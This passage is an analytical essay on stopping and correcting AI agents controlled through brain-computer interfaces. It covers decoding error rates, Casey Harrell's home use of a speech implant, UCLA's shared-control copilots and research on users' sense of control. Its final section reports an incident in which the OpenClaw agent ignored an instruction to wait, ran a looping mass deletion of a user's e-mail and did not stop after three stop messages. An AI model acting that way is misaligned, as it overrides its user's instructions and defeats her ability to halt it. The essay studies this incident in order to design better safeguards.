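Kunz and colleagues did not test a stop command. Suppose, generously, that the system recognises one 98% of the time, so that one attempt in fifty fails. If failures were independent, two attempts in a row would both fail once in 2,500 times, and three in a row once in 125,000, so the user could repeat the command until it worked.

The attempts probably aren't independent, because whatever spoiled the first is often still present during the second. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, which covers T15's use of his implant at home, describes slow shifts in neural activity that the software has to compensate for by continuously recalibrating. In one of Silva and colleagues' participants, an artefact flattened the signal for extended periods, and they excluded the three affected trials. Kunz and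 colleagues also dropped trials from their sentence recordings when the participant coughed, needed care or was interrupted. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of brain signals, but the published accuracies therefore don't cover a coughing fit, during which a user may well need to stop an agent.

A small model shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the share of the time when the signal is so poor that every attempt fails, and *f* the failure rate per attempt the rest of the time. The probability that *n* attempts in a row all fail is

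*q* + (1 − *q*) × *fⁿ*

With *q* and *f* both at 1%, a single attempt fails about 2% of the time, as before. Three in a row fail about 1% of the time, roughly 1,250 times as often as they would if failures were independent. Further attempts after the second hardly help. This conclusion depends heavily on *q*, and I have no measured value for it, so *q* would be one of the more useful numbers for Neuralink to report.

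Repeating the word also takes time. Silva and colleagues' system waited 3 or 3.5 seconds after the start of a detected attempt before it decoded the word, so three tries would take about ten seconds. They expect later versions could be faster. A detector dedicated to one stop word might also need a shorter window.

All this assumes that the decoder is running. If it is paused, the user has to restart it before he can say "stop", which takes either a reliable brain signal or another person's help. Pahwa, Kusner and colleagues (2015), in *Optimizing the Detection of Wakeful and Sleep-Like States*, point out that experimenters normally switch such systems on and off, a task that severe motor disability makes hard for users. A password lock creates a similar problem, because the user must produce the password under pressure before "stop" has any effect. It would be better to keep detecting the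 stop word whenever an agent is working, and accept some unnecessary halts.

The decoder may also already be in use. If Schock is talking to his wife through the implant when he notices that Grok has opened the wrong message, he has to interrupt his own sentence with "stop", and the software must send that word to the agent rather than to the loudspeaker. Separately, the agent may fail to act on a "stop" that was decoded correctly.

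If the implant disconnects, the agent's computer receives nothing, which looks the same as a user who is content to let the agent continue. The computer should therefore halt the agent whenever the connection is lost. This requires no decoding, only a regular signal from the implant whose absence the software can detect.

### Other ways to stop an agent

Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán (2020), in *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, observe that an "undo" command sent through a BCI is subject to the same decoding errors as the command it is meant to undo. The most valuable stop channels therefore still work if the implant fails.

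A switch worked by residual movement is probably the best of these for anyone who can use one. It needs no decoder, responds immediately and can be wired to cut the agent off directly. Silva and colleagues' two participants already spelled words with small head movements, so they could probably have used a head switch. T17 could not have used one. For a user with ALS, someone would have to check regularly that they still can.

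Eye gaze would have worked for T17, who communicated with his eye muscles. He could stop the system without relying on the implant by looking for a moment at a large stop area on the screen. The tracker would have to keep sight of his eyes, though, and Bradford Smith's had worked well only in dark rooms. Marchetti and Priftis (2014), in *Effectiveness of the P3-speller in brain–computer interfaces for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients*, note that the last stages of ALS usually also impair control of eye movements, and that complete paralysis removes it.

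According to 江流川, family members can help to start and stop the speech system that Casey Harrell uses at home. A caregiver could stop an agent by hand in the same way, but only if they are in the room and understand that the user wants it to stop. Closing the computer may not stop an agent that runs on a remote server. The user may also have to get the caregiver's attention through the implant, and Schippers and colleagues warn that caregivers may start to disregard a BCI that produces many false activations. Frequent false alarms could therefore make stopping by hand less reliable too.

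Researchers have also tried to detect the user's reaction to a mistake, without requiring a command. When people see an error, their brain activity changes briefly in a recognisable way, called an error-related potential. Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012), in *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, recorded these signals from the scalps of eleven people spelling with a BCI. Their software classified single responses with a mean accuracy of 89.1%, and cancelling the letters flagged as errors raised spelling speed by 49.0% on average.

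The robot experiment in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* is a closer comparison because an agent can go wrong at any time, whereas a letter appears at a known moment. The software had to detect error signals while participants continuously controlled a robot. It detected 70.0% of errors and raised no false alarm in 86.8% of trials without one. If those rates applied to each step of an agent's work, the system would miss 30% of errors and, assuming the false alarms were independent, interrupt about 94% of faultless 20-step tasks at least once.

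Error signals may be weaker in the people who need them most. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews a test in which error detection improved communication by 0.37 bits per trial for six disabled users, five of them with ALS, compared with 0.73 for able-bodied users. *Feel Your Reach* describes smaller and more varied error signals in eight people with spinal cord injuries than in eight controls. Keyl, Schneiders and colleagues (2019), in *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials Between Individuals With Spinal Cord Injury*, also found a worse signal-to-noise ratio.

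Implanted electrodes could give a cleaner signal. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, used motor cortex activity to damp errors as they developed, without any action by the user, but those were errors in decoding the user's own movements. If Grok picks the wrong contact, nothing in the user's motor cortex signals the mistake beforehand, and his brain can react only if he is watching and notices it. An error signal might reasonably make an agent pause and ask, but I would not rely on one to stop it.

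A timeout halts the agent after a fixed period unless the user approves again, so the agent eventually stops even if he is asleep, the implant has failed and no one else is there. The drawback is that he must approve often. A ten-minute task with a 30-second limit needs about 20 approvals, and if the system independently recognises each one 98% of the time, about a third of such tasks will halt at least once because it missed an approval. Those halts would be mostly harmless but tiresome, and a user who approves every half minute will probably stop reading what he approves.

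Thirty seconds is also long enough for an agent to send several messages. A better design would let the agent read and navigate for several minutes on one approval, but require a new one immediately before it sends, buys or deletes anything. If no answer arrives, the agent should do nothing.

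## Correcting decoding errors: Casey Harrell's two years of home use

Before a user can sensibly approve a command, he has to be able to see and correct the decoded text. Casey Harrell, the man with ALS whom the Stanford paper calls T15, has probably done this more than anyone else. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, follows him up to 678 days after his surgery. His system has a speech decoder, a cursor and a correction screen but no AI agent, so decoding errors are fairly easy to isolate in its records.

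### How independently he used it

Harrell takes part in BrainGate2, a trial conducted by a consortium of universities and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In the summer of 2023 a surgeon at UC Davis placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex. Cables run from sockets on his skull to four computers on a cart, so he can't take the system out of the house.

The study has one participant and no comparison group. It is mostly a log of what he chose to do, plus occasional test sessions. For the first 280 days, a research assistant had to be there, and he used the system for an average of 3.7 hours on the days he used it. The researchers then got permission for his caregivers to set it up without them. His average rose to 9.5 hours, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days.

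Harrell used the system for a total of 3,801 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. According to the paper's abstract, no researchers were present during any of those hours, but the total seems to include the earlier sessions. Going by the daily averages, an assistant was present for about 300 of the hours. The total also includes time when the system was on but he was doing something else, such as watching a video.

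Independence here begins after breakfast, so to speak. Harrell and Card, in *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, describe how his wife starts the computers each morning, cleans the skin around the sockets and plugs him in. Setting up takes about 20 minutes. He then does a few minutes of calibration and can carry on for up to 19 hours without further help. If the eye tracker fails, a caregiver can work the screen for him with an ordinary mouse. (The paper also credits the system with keeping him in full-time employment, whereas Harrell writes that he is "consulting part time". His situation may have changed.)

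### What the 99% and the 92% count

In test sessions, Harrell tried to say sentences shown on a screen, and the researchers compared the decoded words with the originals. The system decoded more than 99% of the words correctly when he tried to produce sound, at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% when he moved his mouth silently, at about 50 words a minute. He found silent speech less tiring and gradually switched to it at home, so 96.5% is the better guide to accuracy in his daily use.

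The 92% is a share of sentences, as rated by Harrell himself, and it has three parts:

- The decoder got 53.3% of sentences completely right.
- Harrell repaired another 12.9% by hand.
- He rated 26.1% as mostly correct.

Harrell counts a sentence as "mostly correct" if at least about two thirds of its words are right. He put "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" in this category. The sentence is grammatical, and a listener could not tell which part Harrell never said.

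So the decoder alone produced an exact sentence only slightly more than half the time. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), a summary from the US health agency that helped fund the work, separates the 13% of sentences he corrected from the 79% he didn't need to correct or chose not to. The opening summary of The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* wrongly applies the 99% figure to the two years of home use, though the article itself reports it correctly.

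Nobody could check his ratings, because only Harrell knew what he had meant to say. He was strict, marking a sentence wrong if "cats" came out as "cat". He also often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect score less likely. The journal's *Peer Review File* reports that he thought he had pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time.

### Repairing a sentence

Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, describe the correction screen, which they designed with Harrell over 22 months. In its latest form it works like this:

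1. The software detects that he is trying to speak, and words appear on the screen about a fifth of a second behind him.
2. He selects "Done" or waits six seconds. The software then goes over the whole sentence again with larger language models, which typically takes a little over a second for sentences of fewer than 20 words.
3. He rates the sentence as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect, by resting his gaze on a large button for half a second to a second.
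4. If he wants to repair it, he first sees other complete sentences that the decoder considered likely. If none is right, he picks out the wrong word and gets a list of replacements that would fit the context. He can also add or delete words, ask for new suggestions, or type the word on an on-screen keyboard.
5. He rates the repaired sentence. He can then have the synthetic voice speak it or paste it into a program on his computer.

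People in the room can read the words as they appear, but the system doesn't speak them or act on them until Harrell tells it to. To send an e-mail, he has to finish the sentence, paste it and click send, which gives him several chances to notice a mistake. A spoken command to an agent could reduce these steps to one.

In the first version of the correction system, Harrell had to repeat the whole sentence whenever a word came out wrong, which proved impractical. Later versions let him do more but took longer. Across the three versions, his average correction time rose from 19 to 34 to 62 seconds, while the share of sentences that ended up fully correct went from 40% to 41% to 59%. Harrell himself estimated his success rate at only 30 to 40%, according to the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*.

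When Harrell succeeded in correcting a sentence, picking a different complete sentence took 18 seconds on average and changing individual words took 46. He changed individual words in 91% of successful repairs. Corrected sentences had about ten words, of which he changed only 1.33 on average. At his usual speed he can say ten words in about 11 seconds, so fixing one word can take four times as long as saying the sentence.

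Harrell left most errors alone. Nearly 47% of his sentences contained at least one error, and he fully repaired a little over a quarter of those sentences. The correction screen only became available on day 227, so he probably repaired a larger share after that. Leaving errors alone is often sensible in conversation, since the listener can ask what he meant.

Schock picks from the suggestions on Neuralink's iPhone keyboard by thought. Harrell almost always uses his eyes on the correction screen, so he can still correct the speech decoder's output when the decoder performs poorly. He can use a brain-controlled cursor there instead, which would matter if ALS weakened his eye movements, but the cursor relies on the same electrodes as the speech decoder.

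Neuralink has not published how often its suggestions include the right word or how long a repair takes. Harrell's experience suggests that a short list won't be enough for commands. When he typed the replacement himself, 76% of the sentences ended up fully correct, compared with 65% when he used the other editing tools. Peracha and colleagues say the keyboard is useful for passwords and proper nouns. A list based on context is weakest in these cases, because "Dan" and "Stan" fit equally well after "send this to".

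### How the decoder learns from his ratings

When Harrell marks a sentence as correct, he gives the software a labelled example of his brain activity. During the day, the decoder trains on these examples in the background. The software has a 67% chance of adding each new sentence to the training data, and otherwise keeps it for testing. It adopts an updated decoder only if it does better on the test sentences. The training also includes data from earlier days, and between sessions the researchers retrain the decoder on everything he has labelled.

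According to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Harrell's system got 90.2% of words right on its second day, with the large vocabulary, and later held 97.5% beyond eight months. Better software accounts for some of the improvement.

A wrong label trains the decoder on a mistake. The researchers warned Harrell about this, so he had good reason to rate carefully. If Neuralink used approved commands in the same way, a user who approved a wrong command without reading it would allow the wrong action and also make the decoder slightly worse. It would be safer to train only on commands that the user has explicitly marked as word-perfect.

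### From word errors to wrong commands

If each word has a probability *w* of being wrong, and errors are independent, a command of *n* words contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ

The middle row below uses Harrell's rate for silent speech in the test sessions, and the bottom row uses Neuralink's reported rate.

| Word error rate | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
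| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3.5% | 16% | 30% | 51% |
| 5.8% | 26% | 45% | 70% |

Harrell's sentences at home averaged 10.7 words, and 46.7% of them had an error before he corrected anything. The formula gives 47% for that length at a 5.8% word error rate, but the match is mostly a coincidence because his errors were clearly not independent. Independent errors at that rate would produce four or more wrong words in only about 0.2% of ten-word sentences. Harrell rated 7.7% of his sentences as incorrect, which by his rule means that more than about a third of the words were wrong. He says the decoder is liable to "get off track" and ruin the whole sentence.

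With errors clustered like this, a rate of 5.8% would have left more of Harrell's sentences without errors. His true rate at home was therefore probably higher than 5.8%, and well above the 3.5% he had in tests. If Neuralink's participant was also reading set sentences, the company's figure could rise in the same way in daily use.

When decoded text is sent to an agent, one wrong word in a fluent sentence may be more dangerous than a completely garbled sentence. The user will notice the garbled sentence, and the agent may well find nothing in it to act on.

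Many single-word errors would do no harm, though. If only one in five changed what the agent does (this share is a guess), the chance of a harmful error in a ten-word command would fall from 45% to about 11% at a 5.8% error rate. Someone who gave 20 such commands a day would still have about two go wrong.

A language model gives little protection against harmful decoding errors. "Transfer fifteen dollars" and "transfer fifty dollars" are both ordinary English, and "do not accept the invitation" is still ordinary English if the "not" is lost. The model may even cause errors, because Harrell's system also uses his recent sentences to choose between candidates. If he had been chatting about Anna and then gave a command about Hannah, the context would make "Anna" the more likely choice.

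Keeping commands short helps less than the table suggests. Harrell says the decoder works much better with more context and does worse on sentences of about three words or fewer. Many useful commands are that short, including "don't send it".

### Reading the command back

The confirmation step for a command to an agent could simply show or speak the decoded words before the agent starts. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* points out that commercial speech aids already let people correct errors before finalising a message. Harrell's rating screen already provides most of what such a confirmation step would need.

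Reading back would catch most decoding errors, but not all. A user might overlook one wrong command in 20, and press the wrong button for one in 100 of those he spots. With errors in 45% of ten-word commands, about 2.7% of all ten-word commands would then still reach the agent with a mistake. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and Harrell's study can't supply a real one, because nobody else could know about an error he overlooked. Fluent sentences like the one about killer whales suggest that the real figure won't be zero.

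An approval step would also catch commands that the user never gave. When Harrell dozed off with the decoder running, it sometimes detected speech and produced nonsense. The researchers counted 3,714 such sentences, about 2.6% of those they analysed, by treating at least two minutes without eye-tracking data as a sign that he was tired or asleep. A wake phrase would block nearly all of these, and a sleeping user would not approve the rest. The six-second pause that ends a sentence on Harrell's screen works for finishing text but would be a bad way to approve an action.

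Correcting decoding errors would not catch the agent's own errors. The system can decode "send the contract to Dan" correctly, and the agent can still choose the wrong Dan or attach last year's contract. Showing the user the agent's plan, with Dan's full address and the file name, would let the user catch both mistakes. The plan would take longer to read than the decoded sentence, and the agent could still depart from it after starting.

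The time that reading back adds depends mainly on how often the user has to repair an error. Reading a correct ten-word command and looking at a button might take four seconds. If he repaired every error at 46 seconds each, reading back would add about 25 seconds to the average command, which takes only 11 seconds to say. Repairing only the harmful errors would reduce the added time to about nine seconds. The screen should therefore let him approve a command with trivial errors, much as Harrell can mark a sentence "mostly correct".

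Even 25 seconds is short compared with what Harrell needed before the implant, when he typed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. At that speed, ten words took him more than a minute and a half. The delay also does less harm with an agent, which can wait, than in conversation, where *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that a confirmation step can interrupt someone's turn to speak.

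Frequent requests could still lead a user to approve without reading. Harrell kept rating his sentences, more than 180,000 in all, but he knew that each rating could improve his decoder.

Harrell turns the rating screen off three or four times a week, sometimes because he has to move his chair out of the eye tracker's range and sometimes because he wants to talk very quickly in an emergency. An agent's user will face similar situations, so he should be able to say "stop" without having to confirm it.

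## Sharing control with an AI: the UCLA cursor and robotic-arm experiment

Harrell corrects a sentence after the decoder produces it and before it has any effect. Someone moving a cursor or a robotic arm through a BCI has to make corrections during the movement, and an AI can help. In this arrangement, called shared control, the user and the AI both shape an action as it happens. Shared control lies between steering a cursor alone and handing Grok a whole task. Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested it in a study published in Nature Machine Intelligence in September 2025.

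### Four people and an EEG cap

The team used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG requires no surgery, but its signal is much noisier than an implant's. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) lists four participants, three without motor impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down. He could presumably use his hands to press a stop button, so his situation was much easier than that of a user who cannot.

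The four were also people who could use EEG control. According to the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), two others with spinal cord injuries came for a day, but the team could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough. Another two controlled a cursor but left for personal reasons.

In the cursor task, participants had 24 seconds to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. The paralysed man's hit rate was 3.9 times as high with the AI copilot, Christine Wei-li Lee reports in *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*. Hart (2025), in *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, credits the participants in general with a nearly fourfold gain, but the 3.9 figure applies only to the paralysed man. The group's conference abstract, *Non-invasive brain-machine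 interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives a figure of up to 4.3 for how quickly users reached the targets.

For the arm, the supplement gives results for a short task, in which participants had to pick up one block and put it on a marked cross:

| Participant | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
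| Unimpaired, H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired, H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The copilot helped everyone, but the paralysed man still failed the short task more than two thirds of the time. Yet in the longer task he moved four blocks to four crosses in about six and a half minutes, which he could not do without the copilot. He probably did better there partly because he could pick up a misplaced block and try again, which may have mattered nearly as much as the copilot's help. The short task ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere.

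In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, bioengineer Eduardo Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept. It had one patient and no control group, and the tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. Still, the difference between 0 and 10 successes in 32 is too large to put down to luck.

### Inferring a goal and changing the movement

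The copilot works because people usually move towards something. If the cursor has drifted roughly towards the upper right for two seconds, the user is more likely to want the target there than the one at the bottom. Sangjoon Lee, a member of the team, told Hart that the copilot infers the user's intent from the surroundings, the dynamics of the task, the history of control and the decoder's current output.

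The simplest way to turn such a guess into help is to blend two commands. Write *U* for the user's decoded command, *A* for the AI's command, and *a* for the AI's share, between 0 and 1. The device then executes

(1 − *a*) × *U* + *a* × *A*

The user has full control when *a* = 0 and the AI does when *a* = 1, as in *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for training robots. Suppose the target is directly to the right. The noisy decoder produces a command of 4 cm per second to the right and 3 cm per second upwards, while the AI's command is 5 cm per second to the right. With *a* = 0.6, the cursor moves right at 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6 cm per second and drifts upwards at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 cm per second.

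UCLA's cursor copilot is a neural network that learned how to help, rather than using a fixed blend of user and AI control. It learned over 1.2 million steps of reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. It also keeps a memory of what has happened so far, so its help can vary from moment to moment.

The arm's copilot is closer to a switch. A vision model finds the blocks and crosses in a camera image, and when the hand comes within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available block or cross, the arm automatically picks up or puts down the block. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) describes another switching method, which executes either the human's action or the copilot's at each moment. Choosing one action avoids a weakness of blending the two. As *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out, the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. If the user steers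 left around a cup and the AI steers right, the average goes straight into the cup.

### When the AI picks the wrong goal

Suppose the user wants to go left at 5 cm per second, but the AI has settled on a target to the right and commands the same speed. With *a* = 0.6, the cursor creeps right at 1 cm per second however hard he tries to go left. In general, if *u* is the user's speed away from the wrong target and *v* the AI's speed towards it, he can turn back only if

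*a* < *u* / (*u* + *v*)

With equal speeds the limit is 0.5, but a noisy decoder lowers it. In the first of two studies in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), an EEG decoder got the direction right about 77% of the time. If it produced the opposite direction the other 23% of the time, the user's average push would be only 54% of full strength, and the limit would fall to about 0.35. This is a problem because people with weak signals need the most help but can override the least of it.

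The UCLA supplement reports wrong actions and later corrections, but no test of overriding the AI at different levels of assistance. It does describe some wrong guesses about the user's goal. In four of the paralysed man's seven four-block trials, the arm acted only on the goal that scored highest for distance and direction of movement. In those trials, it twice failed to put a block on a cross he had reached, and once picked up the wrong block. In the other three, the arm only had to be close enough to any available goal to act.

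An older system with implanted electrodes gives better evidence on overriding. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, tested it with two people who had tetraplegia. It blends commands, but *a* depends on how close the hand is to a good grasping position. Inside a cone 25 cm long that opens out from the object,

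*a* = 1 / (1 + e^(11.6*D* − 6.9))

where *D* falls from 1 at the far end of the cone to 0 at the grasping position. The AI's share is about 1% at the far end, reaches half at roughly 15 cm from the grasping position, and is 99.9% when the hand arrives. If the user steers out of the cone, he has full control again.

By the formula alone, steering out would be nearly impossible at the end, because a command to leave at 20 cm per second would contribute only 0.2 mm per second. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015), which covers the technical side of the same system, explains that the software raises the user's share when his command and the AI's plan differ greatly, so that he can break away. He also has to close the hand himself, so he can refuse a grasp by doing nothing.

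This worked well with two blocks on a table. One participant lifted the correct block in 92% of 24 assisted trials and 46% of 24 unassisted ones, and lifted the wrong block only once with assistance. Muelling and colleagues report four failures in a separate set of 36 assisted trials, and attribute one to a wrong guess about his goal. A video from Downey and colleagues shows him moving away from a block that the system had wrongly selected, so he could override it, though the video doesn't show how reliably. Guessing the user's goal would be harder on a computer screen, where "Delete" may be a centimetre from "Archive" and the cursor follows almost the same path to both.

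### Feeling in control and being in control

Users may not notice when an AI has taken over. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling an action and its effects the sense of agency, and the experiments suggest it is a poor guide to how much control someone has.

Evans and colleagues asked 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping one hand. After each attempt, the participants answered yes or no to whether they had felt in control. In the first study, they said yes 84% of the time when the cursor followed the decoded signal without added delay, and 20% to 34% of the time when the researchers secretly reversed its direction. When the cursor moved at random, they still said yes in about 39% of trials, though this varied widely between people. Their answers depended on how often the cursor went the way they wanted. The decoder's accuracy in reading their brain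 activity explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied how much a computer helped 60 adults follow a moving target with a joystick. The computer removed a set percentage of the distance between the cursor and the target's centre, without telling them. This is the blending formula applied to positions, so their percentages are values of *a*. Participants felt more in control with 33% help than with none. Between 80% and 90%, their sense of control did not differ significantly from its unassisted level, and it fell below that level only at 95% and 100%.

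Together with the limit of 0.5 or less for overriding, this suggests a wide range in which a user may feel in control but be unable to turn the cursor back. The comparison is rough, because Ueda's participants had working hands and the computer always shared their goal. If the AI went for the wrong target, the feeling of control would probably collapse, as it did with Evans's reversed cursor. The user would then notice the problem, but too late to ask for less help.

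Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) found something similar in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*. Seventeen students felt more in control when a computer secretly ignored their wrong key presses, even though it carried out fewer of their commands. This happened when the computer responded after 0.4 or 0.7 seconds but not after 0.1, which is relevant here because BCIs often respond slowly.

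Some evidence points the other way. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* reviews an experiment on assisted mouse pointing that measured the feeling of control indirectly. People tend to perceive the time between their action and its effect as shorter than it is. This illusion survived mild help but weakened significantly with medium and high help. So how much help it takes to weaken the feeling of control depends partly on how researchers measure it. None of these experiments involved people with implants, who may learn over months to tell their own movements from the AI's.

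Fernández says the UCLA approach improves the experience without taking control away from the user. That may be right, but neither a higher hit rate nor a satisfied user would prove it. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that better performance can mask reduced control and recommends measuring how often users override the AI. A direct test would deliberately give the copilot a wrong goal in some trials, vary how strongly it helps, and count how often the user still reaches his intended target.

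### From a shared movement to a delegated task

A user who sees a robotic arm start to go wrong can push it the other way with the same signal he was already using to steer. Schock can't correct Grok this way because, once he has finished his command, Grok in effect has full control until the task ends, unless the designers have provided a confirmation step or a way to stop it. Software also can't blend Schock's choice with Grok's, because there is no average of "send it to Dan" and "send it to Stan".

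The difference comes more from the design than from the type of machine. Downey and colleagues describe an earlier robotic arm that grasped an object automatically when the hand came near and did not let the user abort. For the few seconds of the grasp, the user was in much the same position as someone who has delegated a task.

A good result could also hide how little influence the user had. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had people steer a dot to a square whose colour, which changed unpredictably, decided whether the attempt counted as a success. The steering was almost identical either way, but people felt more in control after a success. A user whose agent usually gets things right may therefore come to feel that he controls it, even if he has never tried to redirect it. (Whether he is responsible for what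 it does is a separate question.)

### Redirecting the agent at each step

An agent could give back some of this influence by letting the user change course between steps. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that does this for web tasks. After the user accepts a plan, the screen shows each step and its actions. He can interrupt at any moment, take over the browser, make a change and let the agent resume. CowPilot, another web agent, suggests a step before executing it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) objects that CowPilot and similar systems take turns with the user and cannot accept a correction while acting. Taking turns may help someone with an implant, because it gives a slow or noisy command time to arrive.

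Suppose the user has asked the agent to send Dan a file. Before opening a message, the agent could highlight the contact it is about to use and show the next most likely one beside it. The user would do nothing if the choice was right, and would select the other contact if it was wrong or if they had changed their mind. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) treats such changes as a normal part of long web tasks, and tests them by having users add to, revise or withdraw a request midway.

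Letting the user correct an agent's mistakes could make it much more reliable. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent gets each of ten steps right 97% of the time and that the errors are independent. It would complete the whole task correctly about 74% of the time. If the user noticed and redirected four out of five wrong steps, the figure would rise to about 94%. The gain depends on the user seeing each step before it takes effect, or at least while he can still undo it.

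Watching every step would also take much of the effort that delegation was meant to save. *Sidekick* (2026) tested a partial remedy with 30 people who answered arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. Clearer signals about what the agent was doing helped them step in when it made errors, without disrupting the arithmetic.

Another option is for the agent to predict when the user will want to intervene. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a model that does this at every step, based on 400 tasks that people and agents carried out together. Agents that used it scored 36.8% higher for perceived usefulness. But an implant user who finds each intervention tiring will let small mistakes pass, and a model trained on his history could wrongly predict that he rarely wants to step in.

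## An agent that went on deleting e-mail after its user told it to stop

Intervening helps only if the agent then changes what it is doing. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that an agent had kept deleting her e-mail while she repeatedly told it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app. Yue ran to the computer and stopped the deletions.

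### What happened to the inbox

For weeks Yue had used the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval. She then asked it to check her real inbox too, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026), who reproduced her post and screenshots on his blog, gives enough detail to reconstruct most of what followed:

1. The agent began running commands to move messages to the trash. A note in one of them called it the "nuclear option", covering everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep.
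2. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing.
3. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent went on issuing commands, one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old".
4. She ran to her Mac mini and killed the relevant processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.
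5. When she later asked what had happened, the agent described its mistake and saved her instruction to a permanent memory file.

Yue attributes the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including both the conversation and the e-mails it reads. When the text gets too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the summary apparently kept the task but left out the instruction to wait.

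This would explain why the deletions started, but not why they continued. The user sent the three orders to stop after the compaction, so it cannot have removed them.

Almost all the evidence comes from Yue, but the main events probably happened as she described them. She had little to gain from telling a story about what she called a "rookie mistake", and OpenClaw's developers changed their stop commands almost immediately in ways that match her messages. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) raises the possibility that none of it was real, since she never tried the single word "stop", and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is cautiously worded.

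The damage may have been smaller than some retellings suggest. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told a trade fair that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. But the command in the screenshot excluded recent messages and those on the keep list. It also moved messages to the trash, and Gmail users can recover a deleted message for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Yue could therefore probably have restored most of the deleted messages, though no account of the incident gives the number deleted or recovered.

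### A message to the agent and a stop outside it

When a user types "stop" to an agent, the model normally reads the word before its next step, along with other text such as the task, the e-mails and its own notes. The model will usually comply, but nothing forces it to. It may misread the message, give it too little weight, or receive it after the damage is done.

An enforced stop works outside the model. Ordinary software ends the agent's program or withdraws its access to the e-mail account, so the agent cannot delete any more e-mail, no matter what the model does next.

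OpenClaw offers both through the same chat box, which is part of what went wrong. Another user told Yue that "stop" on its own would have aborted the run, because the surrounding software acts on that word directly. Her longer messages evidently did not abort it. A test version numbered for the following day added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of Yue's orders.

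By default, any other message sent during a run reaches the model only when the software next calls it, and a command already running can finish first. In one optional setting, messages wait until the run ends, so they cannot stop it. To end a background process, the user has to ask the agent to kill it, so this stop again depends on the agent complying.

A list of exact phrases suits a keyboard better than a speech decoder. A stop phrase works only if it is the entire message, so if the decoder adds a word, "stop" is treated as an ordinary instruction. The same would happen if the software passed on "Hey Neuralink, stop" without removing the wake phrase. Harrell's decoder also performed worst on sentences of three words or fewer. However the system detects that the user wants to stop, the signal should go straight to the software that cuts the agent off, not through the agent's conversation.

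Yue's last safeguard was her physical ability to run to another room and use a keyboard when she saw the deletions on her phone. The Stanford participant T17, who could move only his eyes, could not have reached the keyboard or used it. A caregiver could have gone for him, but would have had to either know which processes to kill or unplug the machine.

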